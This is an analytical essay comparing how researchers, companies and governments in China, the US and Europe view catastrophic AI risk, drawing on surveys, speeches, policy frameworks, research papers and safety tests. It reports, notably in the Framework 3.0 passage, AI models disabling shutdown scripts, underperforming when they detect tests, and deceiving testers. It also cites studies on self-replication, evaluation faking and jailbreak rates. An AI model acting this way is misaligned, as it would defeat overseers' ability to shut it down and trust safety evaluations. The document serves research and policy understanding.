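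The order of questions may also affect the answers. One set of questions asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Another asked the same about every occupation, but only after respondents had considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop workers and AI researchers in turn. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, although the two achievements are nearly the same. Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates differ so much, but they mention the preceding questions as one possible cause. Respondents who were asked about extinction also received the question with the five results, so one answer may have influenced the other. Such an effect would probably be similar in every region, but it could still create an apparent gap by pushing one region's median from 5% to 10% and leaving the others just short.

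Another survey would help show whether the regional gap is real. In July 2025, AlexChalk (2025) asked in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* for more recent results like those from 2023. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, replied that results from a 2024 survey should be out soon. If that survey also finds a median of 10% in Asia and 5% in the West, the gap is much less likely to be due to chance. A change in the medians would not be surprising either, because the 2023 figures predate several generations of AI models.

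### Competition between the United States and China

Zhang and colleagues ran their survey in September and October 2019, three years before the release of ChatGPT. They contacted 3,030 researchers, mostly through papers accepted at two leading conferences, and 524 responded (17%). Each respondent rated five of 13 issues on how important it was for technology companies and governments to manage them carefully over the next ten years, from 0 (not at all important) to 3 (very important).

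Reducing the risks of US–China competition over AI came last, with an average rating of 1.77. American adults had rated the same issue at 2.52 a year earlier. Researchers with first degrees from China rated it at 2.26, compared with 1.90 for those with first degrees from the United States and 1.59 for those with first degrees from Europe. The difference between the Chinese and American groups was not statistically significant. Each person saw only five issues, so about 200 people would have rated this one, and only a fraction of them can have studied in China.

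Because of the wording, the low scores could mean either that researchers thought the competition was not very dangerous or that they doubted companies and governments could do much about it. The higher Chinese score is easier to understand, because people who had studied in China and worked in the West had careers that depended on both countries. They were also more likely than people who had studied in the United States to trust both Chinese and Western technology companies to develop AI in the public interest.

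In 2019, researchers who had studied in China attached at least as much importance to managing this rivalry as their American and European colleagues did. This result does not show what they think now, after years of growing rivalry over AI, or what people who stayed in China thought at the time.

Respondents to the same 2019 survey gave a median probability of 2% to an extremely bad long-run outcome, according to Grace and colleagues, compared with 5% in the AI Impacts surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023. The 2016, 2019 and 2022 surveys all recruited from the same two conferences, so the median can more than double between surveys even within one research community.

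### Familiarity with arguments about safety

Researchers may also disagree because some have never encountered the main arguments. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the NeurIPS conference, and received 111 responses (10%). About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% specialised in AI safety. Most of the safety specialists came from a fellowship in Cambridge that Field had attended.

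The survey asked how well people knew four ideas from the study of AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same means, such as preserving themselves. Some 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. For the alignment problem, the general difficulty of making AI systems do what people want, the share was 33%. Everyone knew something about machine learning algorithms. (Field's abstract says that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but the detailed results imply that at least 37% had.)

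The least concerned respondents tended to be those who knew least about these ideas. Field identifies two clusters of belief. One group sees AI as a tool that its operators can always switch off, and thinks that others exaggerate the danger of catastrophe. The other expects advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation and is more worried. Yet 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% thought that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

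Field recommends explaining the basic concepts more clearly, which assumes that knowledge leads to concern. Causation could also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. The same ambiguity applies to the 2023 AI Impacts survey, in which the median estimate for extinction was 9% among respondents who had thought a lot about the question and 5% among those who had thought little about it. More than half of respondents also said that concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Many researchers who know little about safety arguments may therefore believe that the worried people are ill-informed.

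Field compares professions rather than countries, and the averages for safety specialists are very uncertain because they rest on about ten people at most. But if familiarity does affect concern, it could also produce differences between countries. Most of the technical terms come from English-language writing, and a Chinese researcher might worry about an AI system resisting shutdown without knowing the phrase "instrumental convergence". A survey for Chinese researchers would do better to describe each idea in plain words and ask whether respondents had come across it before.

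### Doubts about an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems design better AI systems, which do the same in turn, until progress no longer requires people. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews about this process with 25 of the 182 researchers invited. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Eleven of the participants worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies or non-profits.

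Twenty of the 25 participants considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI systems could improve themselves in this way. But the sample was not representative, and it probably favoured people who took the idea seriously. Seven had written about the subject or related technology, eight had taken part in relevant conference workshops, and ten came through personal contacts or recommendations from other participants.

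Field and colleagues report that participants with experience of Chinese AI research described widespread scepticism about an intelligence explosion. They do not say how many such participants there were and quote only one, a professor from China. When the professor raised the subject on Weibo, a Chinese social network, people didn't think it was possible or thought it was years away. The professor also said that Chinese AI companies were very focused on applications and wanted to make money from AI. Participants gave similar accounts of Germany and Britain, and a doctoral student contrasted them with the "completely different mindset" of Silicon Valley. Field and colleagues call the international evidence speculative.

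This is very weak evidence about China. The people who reply to a professor on Weibo may not be AI researchers, and "impossible" and "years away" are quite different opinions. The professor predicted elsewhere in the interview that companies will try to remove humans from AI research once humans slow it down, and so does not seem to share the doubt. The study's list of leading AI companies is xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, so nobody in that group represented a Chinese developer.

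The European evidence may also reflect a difference between academia and industry rather than between countries, if participants based their accounts of Germany and Britain mainly on universities. Participants at leading companies regularly discussed an intelligence explosion and said that their managers encouraged this, while academics were more sceptical and sometimes feared that colleagues would think them cranks. Interviews with staff at Google DeepMind's London headquarters and with academics at American universities would help to separate the effect of sector from that of country. Across the whole sample, 16 of the 25 interviews included some scepticism about explosive growth on technical grounds.

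The interviews are consistent with the higher Asian median for extinction, because a researcher may think that AI will improve gradually and still fear that people will lose control of it, or that someone will use it to make a virus. The AI Impacts survey found a similar mixture of views in 2023. The median respondent thought it about as likely as not that the argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct, but gave only a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of machines surpassing humans at every task.

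The survey is stronger evidence of what people who studied in Asia think about extinction. Its Asian median probably reflects hundreds of answers to a fixed question, while the interviews' claim about China rests on an unstated number of second-hand accounts. The interviews are more useful for suggesting why opinions differ. If Chinese companies reward employees for products and seldom discuss self-improving AI, those employees may doubt that it will happen even though they have not considered the arguments in depth. Neither study can show how common that doubt is among researchers in China.

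Surveys run inside China could address this more directly if they asked the same questions as surveys elsewhere. The Center for Long-Term AI, led by the AI scientist Zeng Yi, asked its respondents about a pause, but their answers are weak evidence of how likely they thought a catastrophe was. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10% may oppose a pause because other countries might ignore it, while concern about lost jobs may lead someone to support one even if they put that chance at nearly zero. To produce figures comparable with those of AI Impacts, a survey would have to select people by where they work and ask them the AI Impacts question in Chinese. It would also need to reach employees of companies such as Baidu and Alibaba who do not publish at the main conferences, and convince them that their employers would not see their answers.

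## Public statements by scientists, companies and governments

Speeches, open letters and policy documents have named authors, whereas survey respondents are usually anonymous. These statements show what people can say in public and who says it, but not what most researchers or officials believe.

*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024), by Akash Wasil and Tim Durgin, collects public statements by leading technical and policy figures in both countries. Experts in each had expressed concern about intelligence explosions, AI systems that escape human control, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The statements show that these dangers are discussed in China as well as the United States, but they are weak evidence of how common the concern is, because the collection doesn't count experts who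 said nothing. A few famous Chinese scientists may fear an intelligence explosion while most of their colleagues doubt that one will happen, as the interviews by Field and colleagues suggested.

Chinese experts also speak under tighter political limits. According to Logogram's newsletter essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, they generally avoid contradicting Communist Party guidelines, and some repeat messages that officials have told them to promote. They have much more freedom on questions the leadership has not settled. A warning about AI is therefore better evidence of a Chinese scientist's own opinion if it came before the leadership adopted similar language. American executives face fewer political limits, but they must consider investors, customers and regulators.

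### Scientists and companies in China

Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences has given some of the starkest warnings. In July 2023 he told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction in both the short and long term, and that nobody had given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect people. That year he also signed an open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments. In April 2026, on a panel with US Senator Bernie Sanders, he said there was no practical way to make superintelligence safe enough to rule out a catastrophe. These statements appear in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, a Californian institute that campaigns for an international halt to superintelligence development. MIRI chose quotations that support its case, but Zeng has been consistent for three years, starting well before China's leaders spoke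 publicly about losing control of AI.

Andrew Yao, the Tsinghua computer scientist, warned in June 2025 that large models will deceive people once they are intelligent enough, and called for attention to "existential risks". He also helped found a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, according to Tsinghua AIR's *防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). Yao and Zeng, who have both publicly discussed human extinction, hold leading positions in CnAISDA, the network that represents China to foreign safety institutes.

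Zhou Bowen, who directs the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, talks more about balancing safety and capability than about extinction. Under his "AI-45° Law", the two should advance equally, so that a graph of one against the other rises at 45 degrees. Neither has an agreed unit, and rescaling an axis would change the angle, so the law can serve as a slogan but not as a test. His laboratory has also proposed a "causal ladder" of safety techniques. The lowest rung is training that makes a model roughly follow human wishes, the next lets people intervene in how it works, and the highest has the model reflect on its own actions and values. Logogram finds the arrangement questionable in places, since similar training methods appear on different rungs, but credits the laboratory with some of the best Chinese work on testing for dangerous capabilities.

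Two older scientists both take the risks seriously but have very different views. Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed the 2023 pause letter but later said that it was better to build stronger defences than to weaken the technology. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua said in 2022 that people had already lost control of machines whose intelligence was still rudimentary. He meant that engineers could not reliably steer neural networks, a much weaker claim than that AI will resist human authority.

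Logogram argues that such statements are unlikely to be a show for foreigners, because most of its sources are in Chinese and many are speeches to audiences in China. This argument is convincing for Huang, Zhou and Zhang, but less so for Zeng, who made several of his best-known remarks to international audiences. However, Zeng also signed a letter calling for a pause, which makes it very unlikely that he was repeating Beijing's policy.

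Chinese companies have been more cautious. In December 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a pledge to test their models for safety. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw this as evidence of a surprising consensus between Chinese and American developers. Alex Colville of the China Media Project replies that ten of the 17 also contributed to the 2025 standards that put political content first. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre, reports that DeepSeek chief executive Liang Wenfeng and Z.ai co-founder Tang Jie have since spoken publicly about AGI, emphasising safety evaluation and responsible deployment.

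### From a think-tank ranking to Framework 3.0

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, published a 58-page report on AI safety in November 2025. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* explains that CAICT proposed ranking risks by their severity, their likelihood and the maturity of the technology behind them. Data leaks from chatbots were a medium priority because they are likely but not very severe. Loss of control over AGI was a "medium-low" priority. CAICT considered this extremely severe but unlikely in the near term, and recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

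Whether this ranking is reasonable depends on how one combines the factors. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance over the next few years that AI kills a billion people. The expected toll (probability times deaths) is 100,000, far more than from any likely chatbot leak. Ranking risks by expected deaths would therefore put loss of control near the top. CAICT could answer that officials can regulate leaks today, whereas nobody yet knows what a rule against loss of control should require. That is a reason to regulate leaks first, but not to spend less on research into loss of control. The ranking also predates the break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026.

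President Xi Jinping gave the subject much greater political weight in July 2026, when he told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" (Xi 2026, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI*). He also called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems to keep AI "always under human control". Premier Li Qiang had already said at the same conference a year earlier that humanity should always control AI, according to Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap*. But Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that she knows of no earlier occasion when Xi used the term "loss of control" (失控) specifically about AI.

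Xi uses the phrase only once, near the end of a speech mostly about development and international cooperation. MIRI's memo overstates its prominence by joining parts of two sentences and omitting Xi's words about developing AI for good. Even so, a general secretary's wording has practical effects in China because officials and drafting committees reuse it.

Two months later, on 14 September 2026, the standards committee TC260 issued its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which repeats Xi's list of laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response almost word for word. Its drafters included institutes attached to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). But a comparison of the framework's three editions shows that its concern about loss of control predates Xi's speech. Details of the first two editions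 come from *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report carried by CNA.

| Edition | Treatment of loss of control |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2024 | Future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control |
| 2.0, September 2025 | A sudden leap in intelligence might come first; "preventing loss of control" becomes a governing principle |
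| 3.0, September 2026 | Existing models have reportedly resisted shutdown, hidden their abilities from testers and broken into outside systems; AI that improves itself may outrun human control |

The third edition is more concrete, describing models that changed or disabled a shutdown script to continue a task, and others that deliberately performed worse once they detected a test. TC260 warns that such behaviour could make safety tests unreliable and let a system evade human intervention. The committee also calls for research into shared international norms on "catastrophic risks" (灾难性风险) from AI and for prompt action against threats to human survival.

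The same document makes AI development the "first priority" (第一要务). TC260 also lists foreign export controls as a safety risk because they could cut off China's supply of chips and software. The framework is not binding. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted this about the second edition, but considered it a useful guide to official thinking and a possible preview of technical standards and regulations.

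### American warnings and the refusal to slow down

The best-known American text is the statement on extinction that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published on 30 May 2023. It is a single sentence, which pollsters have since quoted. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, and so did Zeng Yi. The statement was short enough that people could sign it without agreeing on how likely extinction is or what to do about it, and it did not commit them to building AI more slowly.

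By 2026 the debate was about how fast AI should advance. An open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared in July, and on 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and cooperating globally, according to the news agency ANI. Anthropic committed to the first of these proposals without waiting for others. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly backed the essay, but the industry had not agreed on basic standards for independent evaluation, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026).

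Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, went further, putting the chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade above 10%, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). The median researcher in the 2023 AI Impacts survey put the chance of human extinction or severe disempowerment within a century at 5%. Hubinger knows more than most respondents about the newest systems, but he has chosen to work on their dangers, so his estimate cannot be taken as typical of the profession.

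OpenAI opposes fully autonomous recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems would develop their successors without people, until someone can do it safely. The company warns in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* that humans could lose practical control over AI development if research moves faster than they can follow. In response, it proposes only international technical standards that each government could adopt or ignore. InfoCom reports that OpenAI does not intend these standards as a licensing system or as compulsory testing before release.

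In late September President Trump rejected the idea of slowing AI development, saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and promising never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press and CBS News. He and the heads of six technology companies then signed a legally non-binding accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The White House's position on catastrophic risk therefore differs from that of leading American laboratories such as Anthropic.

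In November 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that would require independent testing and let the state order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous model and cap recursive self-improvement, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). In an academic essay a year earlier, Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, had proposed a law that would allow the State Council, China's cabinet, to suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk systems. He cited warnings that superintelligence could threaten human survival, and called for strict conditions to prevent abuse of the power. Neither proposal was law, but they show that an emergency stop has respectable advocates in both countries.

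### Systemic risk in the EU and security in Britain

The central term in EU law is "systemic risk", which the AI Act of 2024 ties to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant effect on the EU market, because of the number of people a model reaches or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products and services built on the model. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations.

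Systemic risk therefore only partly overlaps with catastrophic risk. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths, so it could cover a model that violated the rights of millions without killing anyone. But it excludes risks from specialised tools, however dangerous, such as a program that only designs proteins.

The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, addresses catastrophe more directly. It names four systemic risks that signatories must always assess: CBRN weapons, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Loss of control includes situations in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Signatories must base decisions to develop, release or use a model on whether its systemic risks are acceptable, and must make particular people responsible for those risks (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused,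 but the AI Act requires even companies that don't sign to assess and reduce systemic risks. European officials have thus made loss of control a matter of legal compliance while rarely mentioning extinction in public.

British leaders at first used stronger language. In October 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak warned that in the most extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely, though he added that people need not lose sleep over it. A week later his government hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where countries including China and the United States signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". When a later government renamed the AI Safety Institute, ministers emphasised the misuse of AI for weapons, cyber attacks and crime. The institute still studies loss of control, so its research changed less than the official language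 did. That language also places no legal duties on developers, whereas the term "systemic risk" in EU law does.

### What Chinese officials mean by control

Specialists disagree about whether Chinese officials are sincerely worried about losing control of AI. Those who think so can point to the steadily rising rank of the officials discussing it. In 2023 China's ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, said that humanity must be able to press the stop button at critical moments. A vice-premier warned of reckless competition over AI in January 2025, Li Qiang spoke of human control that July, and Xi followed a year later. In DigiChina, Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, offers a reason for the concern. She writes that leaders regarded the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem when Chinese models lagged behind, but Chinese companies are now approaching the frontier. On this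 account, officials are sincerely worried partly out of self-interest, because a Chinese model could now be the one that escapes human control.

Domestic rules support this view better than speeches do. In May 2026 the CAC and two other agencies identified "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents. They required developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, according to CNA. China has also begun drafting a compulsory standard for the safety of agents. CNA argues that Beijing will delay AI when governance lags, and cites 2023, when Chinese companies postponed chatbot launches for months while regulators finished their rules. But those rules were largely about content, so the delay does not show that Beijing would hold back a model out of fear that it might escape.

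Others think the main purpose is international standing. Xi used the same speech to welcome the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai and to promise developing countries 5,000 places on AI training programmes and seminars. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes the organisation as a bid to compete with the United States over global governance and to draw poorer countries towards Chinese AI. A conference participant quoted by Fortune (2026) took the speech as a signal that China can be a reliable partner to the developing world. Some critics argue more harshly that Beijing uses safety talks as a pretext for complaining about export controls. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* reports that these critics point to China's record in arms control and military communication, and allows that they may be right.

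The texts support this argument. Xi objected to countries "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. TC260 listed export controls among its safety risks and published a full English version of its framework, so the drafters had foreign readers in mind. But a wish for international standing does not easily explain the rules for agents, which burden Chinese developers and win little praise abroad. A government can also benefit from expressing a concern it sincerely holds. Lu herself leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic.

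Another objection is that "control" means control by the Party. Colville tested this by asking three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Two recommended none and praised the government's work, while the third recommended some along with government-sponsored initiatives. Sample test questions marketed as a supplement to the 2025 standards treat such efforts as "undermining national unity". A developer can therefore pass a Chinese safety review partly by making its model less informative. CAICT's own report supports part of the argument, finding that foreign safety tests concentrate on frontier risks and malicious intent, while Chinese tests concentrate on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values.

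Arcesati distinguishes "loss of control" from "controllable" (可控), which has long been a common term in Chinese AI policy and can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She thinks "loss of control" probably means AI systems malfunctioning or misbehaving, but she is not convinced that Chinese leaders worry about misalignment in the way Western safety researchers do. An essay in the Party's main theoretical journal, published the day before Xi's speech, suggested a broader meaning that includes preserving human judgement and power.

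Framework 3.0 settles part of this dispute, because TC260 wrote about models that disable shutdown scripts and deceive their testers, a concern that cannot plausibly be read as censorship. The committee also worries about models that output "illegal information", which in China includes political speech. Chinese regulators evidently want to control both what AI says and what it does. Xi's single sentence is harder to interpret because he gave no example of the loss of control he had in mind.

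Better evidence would come from a decision that required Beijing to give up something it values, such as a decision to restrict open-weight models. Nobody can recall these models once they are released, and TC260 acknowledges that users can remove their safeguards and that no one can repair every copy. Yet Xi encouraged open source at WAIC, and Schaefer sees the popularity of Chinese open models as a rare chance to make other countries depend on Chinese technology. Arcesati noted reports in 2026 that China might restrict access to some of these models, but could not tell whether officials feared misalignment or the leakage of know-how to rivals. Limits on the most dangerous models would suggest a concern for safety if they applied equally to Chinese and foreign users, but an effort to protect know-how if they applied only to foreigners.

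### Whether warnings of extinction favour American companies

Chinese commentators also have doubts about Western sincerity. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, which Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy republished, Dong Ting (2025) argues that countries and companies now compete to define AI risk. She asks why, if the threat is existential, governments sign declarations and then go back to competing. Her answer is that nobody can yet prove which AI risk is greatest, so each party promotes the definition that suits it. In her view, talk of existential risk from frontier models draws attention to Silicon Valley and makes American companies look like indispensable partners in controlling the danger.

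State media made a cruder version of the argument after Amodei's essay. China Daily called the appeals by Amodei, Altman and Musk a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance and compared their plan to a club that writes its rules before inviting anyone. Global Times called Anthropic's proposal a "Cold War playbook". In Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, Chinese experts make a milder complaint, asking why the United States presents itself as the leader on AI safety when it lacks even a basic federal framework for regulating AI. Trump's refusal to slow down makes that complaint hard to answer.

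The suspicion about companies is partly reasonable. A slowdown agreed among the leading companies could protect their position, and large companies may be able to afford costly safety rules more easily than new competitors can. But some of the people issuing warnings had little to gain. Jacob Coxon, who told the public that AI developers seriously believe their technology could kill humanity by the end of the decade, left Anthropic before his shares in the company vested, according to the broadcaster NDTV. Zeng and Yao, who have no American company to promote, have warned of existential risk too.

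Dong's account of national positions also fits the texts less well than it first appears. She associates Europe with ethics and "trustworthy AI", but two months before her essay the EU published a code that names loss of control and weapons of mass destruction as risks. Her description of the United States fits its companies better than the Trump administration. But she is fairer than the newspapers because she applies the argument to China as well. She says Beijing's description of AI safety as a "global public good" also serves a national interest, since it challenges Western dominance of the rules. She also insists that a risk can be real even if people describe it in self-serving ways.

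On 14 September 2026 China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, responded to the American appeals by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The next day, when reporters asked about the same warnings, he said countries must promptly strengthen safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control".

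## Research papers and published safety tests

Chinese researchers publish several times as many papers on frontier AI safety as they did in early 2024, and many study the same problems as Western researchers. Chinese AI companies have been slower to act. In outside tests, their models are usually easier to misuse than those of OpenAI and Anthropic, although some other Western developers also have poor safety records.

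### What counts as a frontier safety paper

Concordia AI keeps a database of Chinese papers on AI safety. In *The State of AI Safety in China*, it counted nearly 15 a month over the six months to May 2024, up from an average of six a month over the previous seven months. The count covers papers and preprints that had a substantial contribution from Chinese authors and studied either large general-purpose models or AI models for science. Concordia left out work on smaller models, autonomous weapons and most of AI security, such as protecting a model's weights from theft.

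The total depends largely on these rules. Papers on watermarks and deepfake detection count, though they have little to do with mass deaths. Much research on interpretability, the study of how models work internally, does not count, because researchers often do it on small models. The total would be much lower if it covered only weapons and loss of control, and higher if it included security and small models.

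The definition can also exaggerate growth. Suppose a university group studied attacks on small image classifiers in 2023 and switched to the same attacks on large language models in 2025. Its papers would be counted from 2025, even if nobody in the group had become more worried about catastrophe.

Concordia's list of leading research groups shrank from 13 in October 2023 to 11 in May 2024, even though the number of papers was rising, because Concordia had tightened its criteria. A group now needed a researcher among the last two or three authors on at least three papers. Some groups are also hard to classify by nationality. One of the 11 belongs to Microsoft Research Asia, and the relevant work at another, ByteDance, came from researchers based in the United States.

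By his own reading of the database, Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, puts the number of Chinese papers at 50 to 60 a month by mid-2026 in the episode *Nathan Goes to China*. He describes a more than tenfold rise from "a couple" a month in 2023, but Concordia's published average for most of that year was six. His figure is eight to ten times that average and three to four times the early 2024 level.

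Labenz, a podcaster, also guesses that researchers in the United States and other English-speaking countries publish between 50 and a few hundred such papers a month. At 50, China would already publish about as many, while at 300 the English-speaking countries would publish five or six times as many as China. His estimate also leaves out most of the EU. A fair comparison would apply Concordia's rules to every country and give the results as a share of all AI papers, since the number of safety papers may have grown only because AI research grew.

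### How closely the research matches

Labenz pairs several Chinese papers with Western work on the same question. *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line* (2024) is about whether models can copy themselves, which the American group Palisade Research also studies. *Evaluation Faking* (2025) examines whether models behave differently when they recognise a safety test, which Anthropic has also investigated. *R²AI* (2025), whose last author is Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, cites a Western research programme on "guaranteed safe AI" in its opening paragraph.

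Labenz picked these papers because they resemble Western ones, so they cannot show how common the resemblance is. Other sources suggest that it is fairly common. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reports Chinese papers on safer protein models and on measuring the risk of AI agents replicating themselves. Some Chinese work adds local concerns. FLAMES, a test from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, covers the usual standards of harmlessness along with Chinese values such as harmony.

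Ideas seem to travel mostly from West to East. In July 2026 Labenz attended the launch of an AI safety hub at Tsinghua, where researchers' slides carried the logos of Apollo Research, METR and the UK AI Security Institute as prior work. One Chinese technology company, he says, runs an AI agent that reports daily on American discussion of AI safety, and he knows of little that goes the other way. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has also used the British institute's testing software, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*

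Some work has both Chinese and Western authors. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a research agenda from the Singapore AI Safety Institute, has a steering committee that includes Andrew Yao and Xue Lan from China as well as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. In 2024 Chinese and American companies helped to write or review two standards for testing AI security, one of them drafted mainly by employees of China's Ant Group. These examples involve prominent scientists and large companies, so they don't show how often ordinary research teams write together. Better measures would be the share of papers in Concordia's database that have a co-author at a Western institution and the number of Western papers that cite papers in the database.

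### Tests of Chinese and American models

Concordia also tests models through its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, described in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. The platform began in 2025 with models from 15 developers and covered cyber attacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Each model gets a capability score, based on tests of skills such as exploiting flaws in software, and a safety score, based on tests such as whether it refuses harmful requests. The most worrying models have high capability scores and low safety scores. By July 2026 the platform plotted 47 models and had added manipulation as a fifth risk, according to The Cognitive Revolution.

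The 2025 results showed no clear split between Chinese and American models. Among the American models, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude had consistently low risk, while xAI's Grok showed a sharp rise in loss-of-control risk. Among the Chinese models, the risk indices of DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen rose and then fell for cyber, biological and chemical misuse, while Tencent's Hunyuan showed a steep rise in biological risk. Only Claude and GPT models consistently scored above 80 on a test of 31 jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards.

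Labenz found that by 2026 safety had roughly kept pace with capability in proprietary models, most of them American, but had lagged behind in open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Concordia's 2025 report had found proprietary and open-weight models about equally safe except in biology. The gap may have widened, or the two comparisons may have weighted the tests differently.

Loss of control is harder to measure than misuse. Concordia AI treats honesty as an early warning sign, and in 2025 only four models scored above 80 on its honesty test, while 30% scored below 50. But a chatbot that misstates facts would not necessarily resist its operators. In May 2026, Concordia's *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August, Concordia reported that risk indices had risen severalfold. It had launched a new version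 of the platform in July, so changes in the tests could explain part of the rise.

The state think tank CAICT runs a separate testing programme. In July 2025 it released safety evaluations of 15 coding models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai), according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable. In CAICT's tests of coding models, most lacked adequate safeguards against misuse for cyber attacks, according to Concordia AI. CAICT has also reported that harmful output from one unnamed Chinese reasoning model rose by 200% when testers tried to provoke it.

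CAICT invited companies to register for tests in June and July 2026, and planned to issue certificates and publish results afterwards. The five categories include coding-model safety, smartphones and development platforms, so only part of the programme concerns catastrophic risk. CAICT has usually left model names out of its results, which may encourage companies to take part but prevents customers and foreign researchers from seeing which models are dangerous.

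*Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), published by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), is the harshest American assessment. Remler examines seven leading Chinese developers and finds that they systematically underinvest in safeguards against cyber misuse. DeepSeek's R1 model refused harmful cyber requests less than half as often as GPT-4o or Claude Opus 4.5. Agents built on DeepSeek were also 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. That ratio doesn't show how common the behaviour was, since it could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%, and it covers only one of the seven developers. The list of seven is also inconsistent, with Baidu in the summary and ByteDance in the main text. Remler's evidence on cyber capabilities is stronger, and some of it comes from Concordia's standardised tests.

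The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) covers all three regions. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, which has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic AI risk. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey that Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not answer, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Overall scores run from 0 to 4.3.

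| Company | Main base | Overall score | Safety frameworks | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | B- | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | Britain, American owner | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | C- | D- | F |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | D- | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | D- | C- | F |
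| xAI | United States | 0.65 | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F | F |

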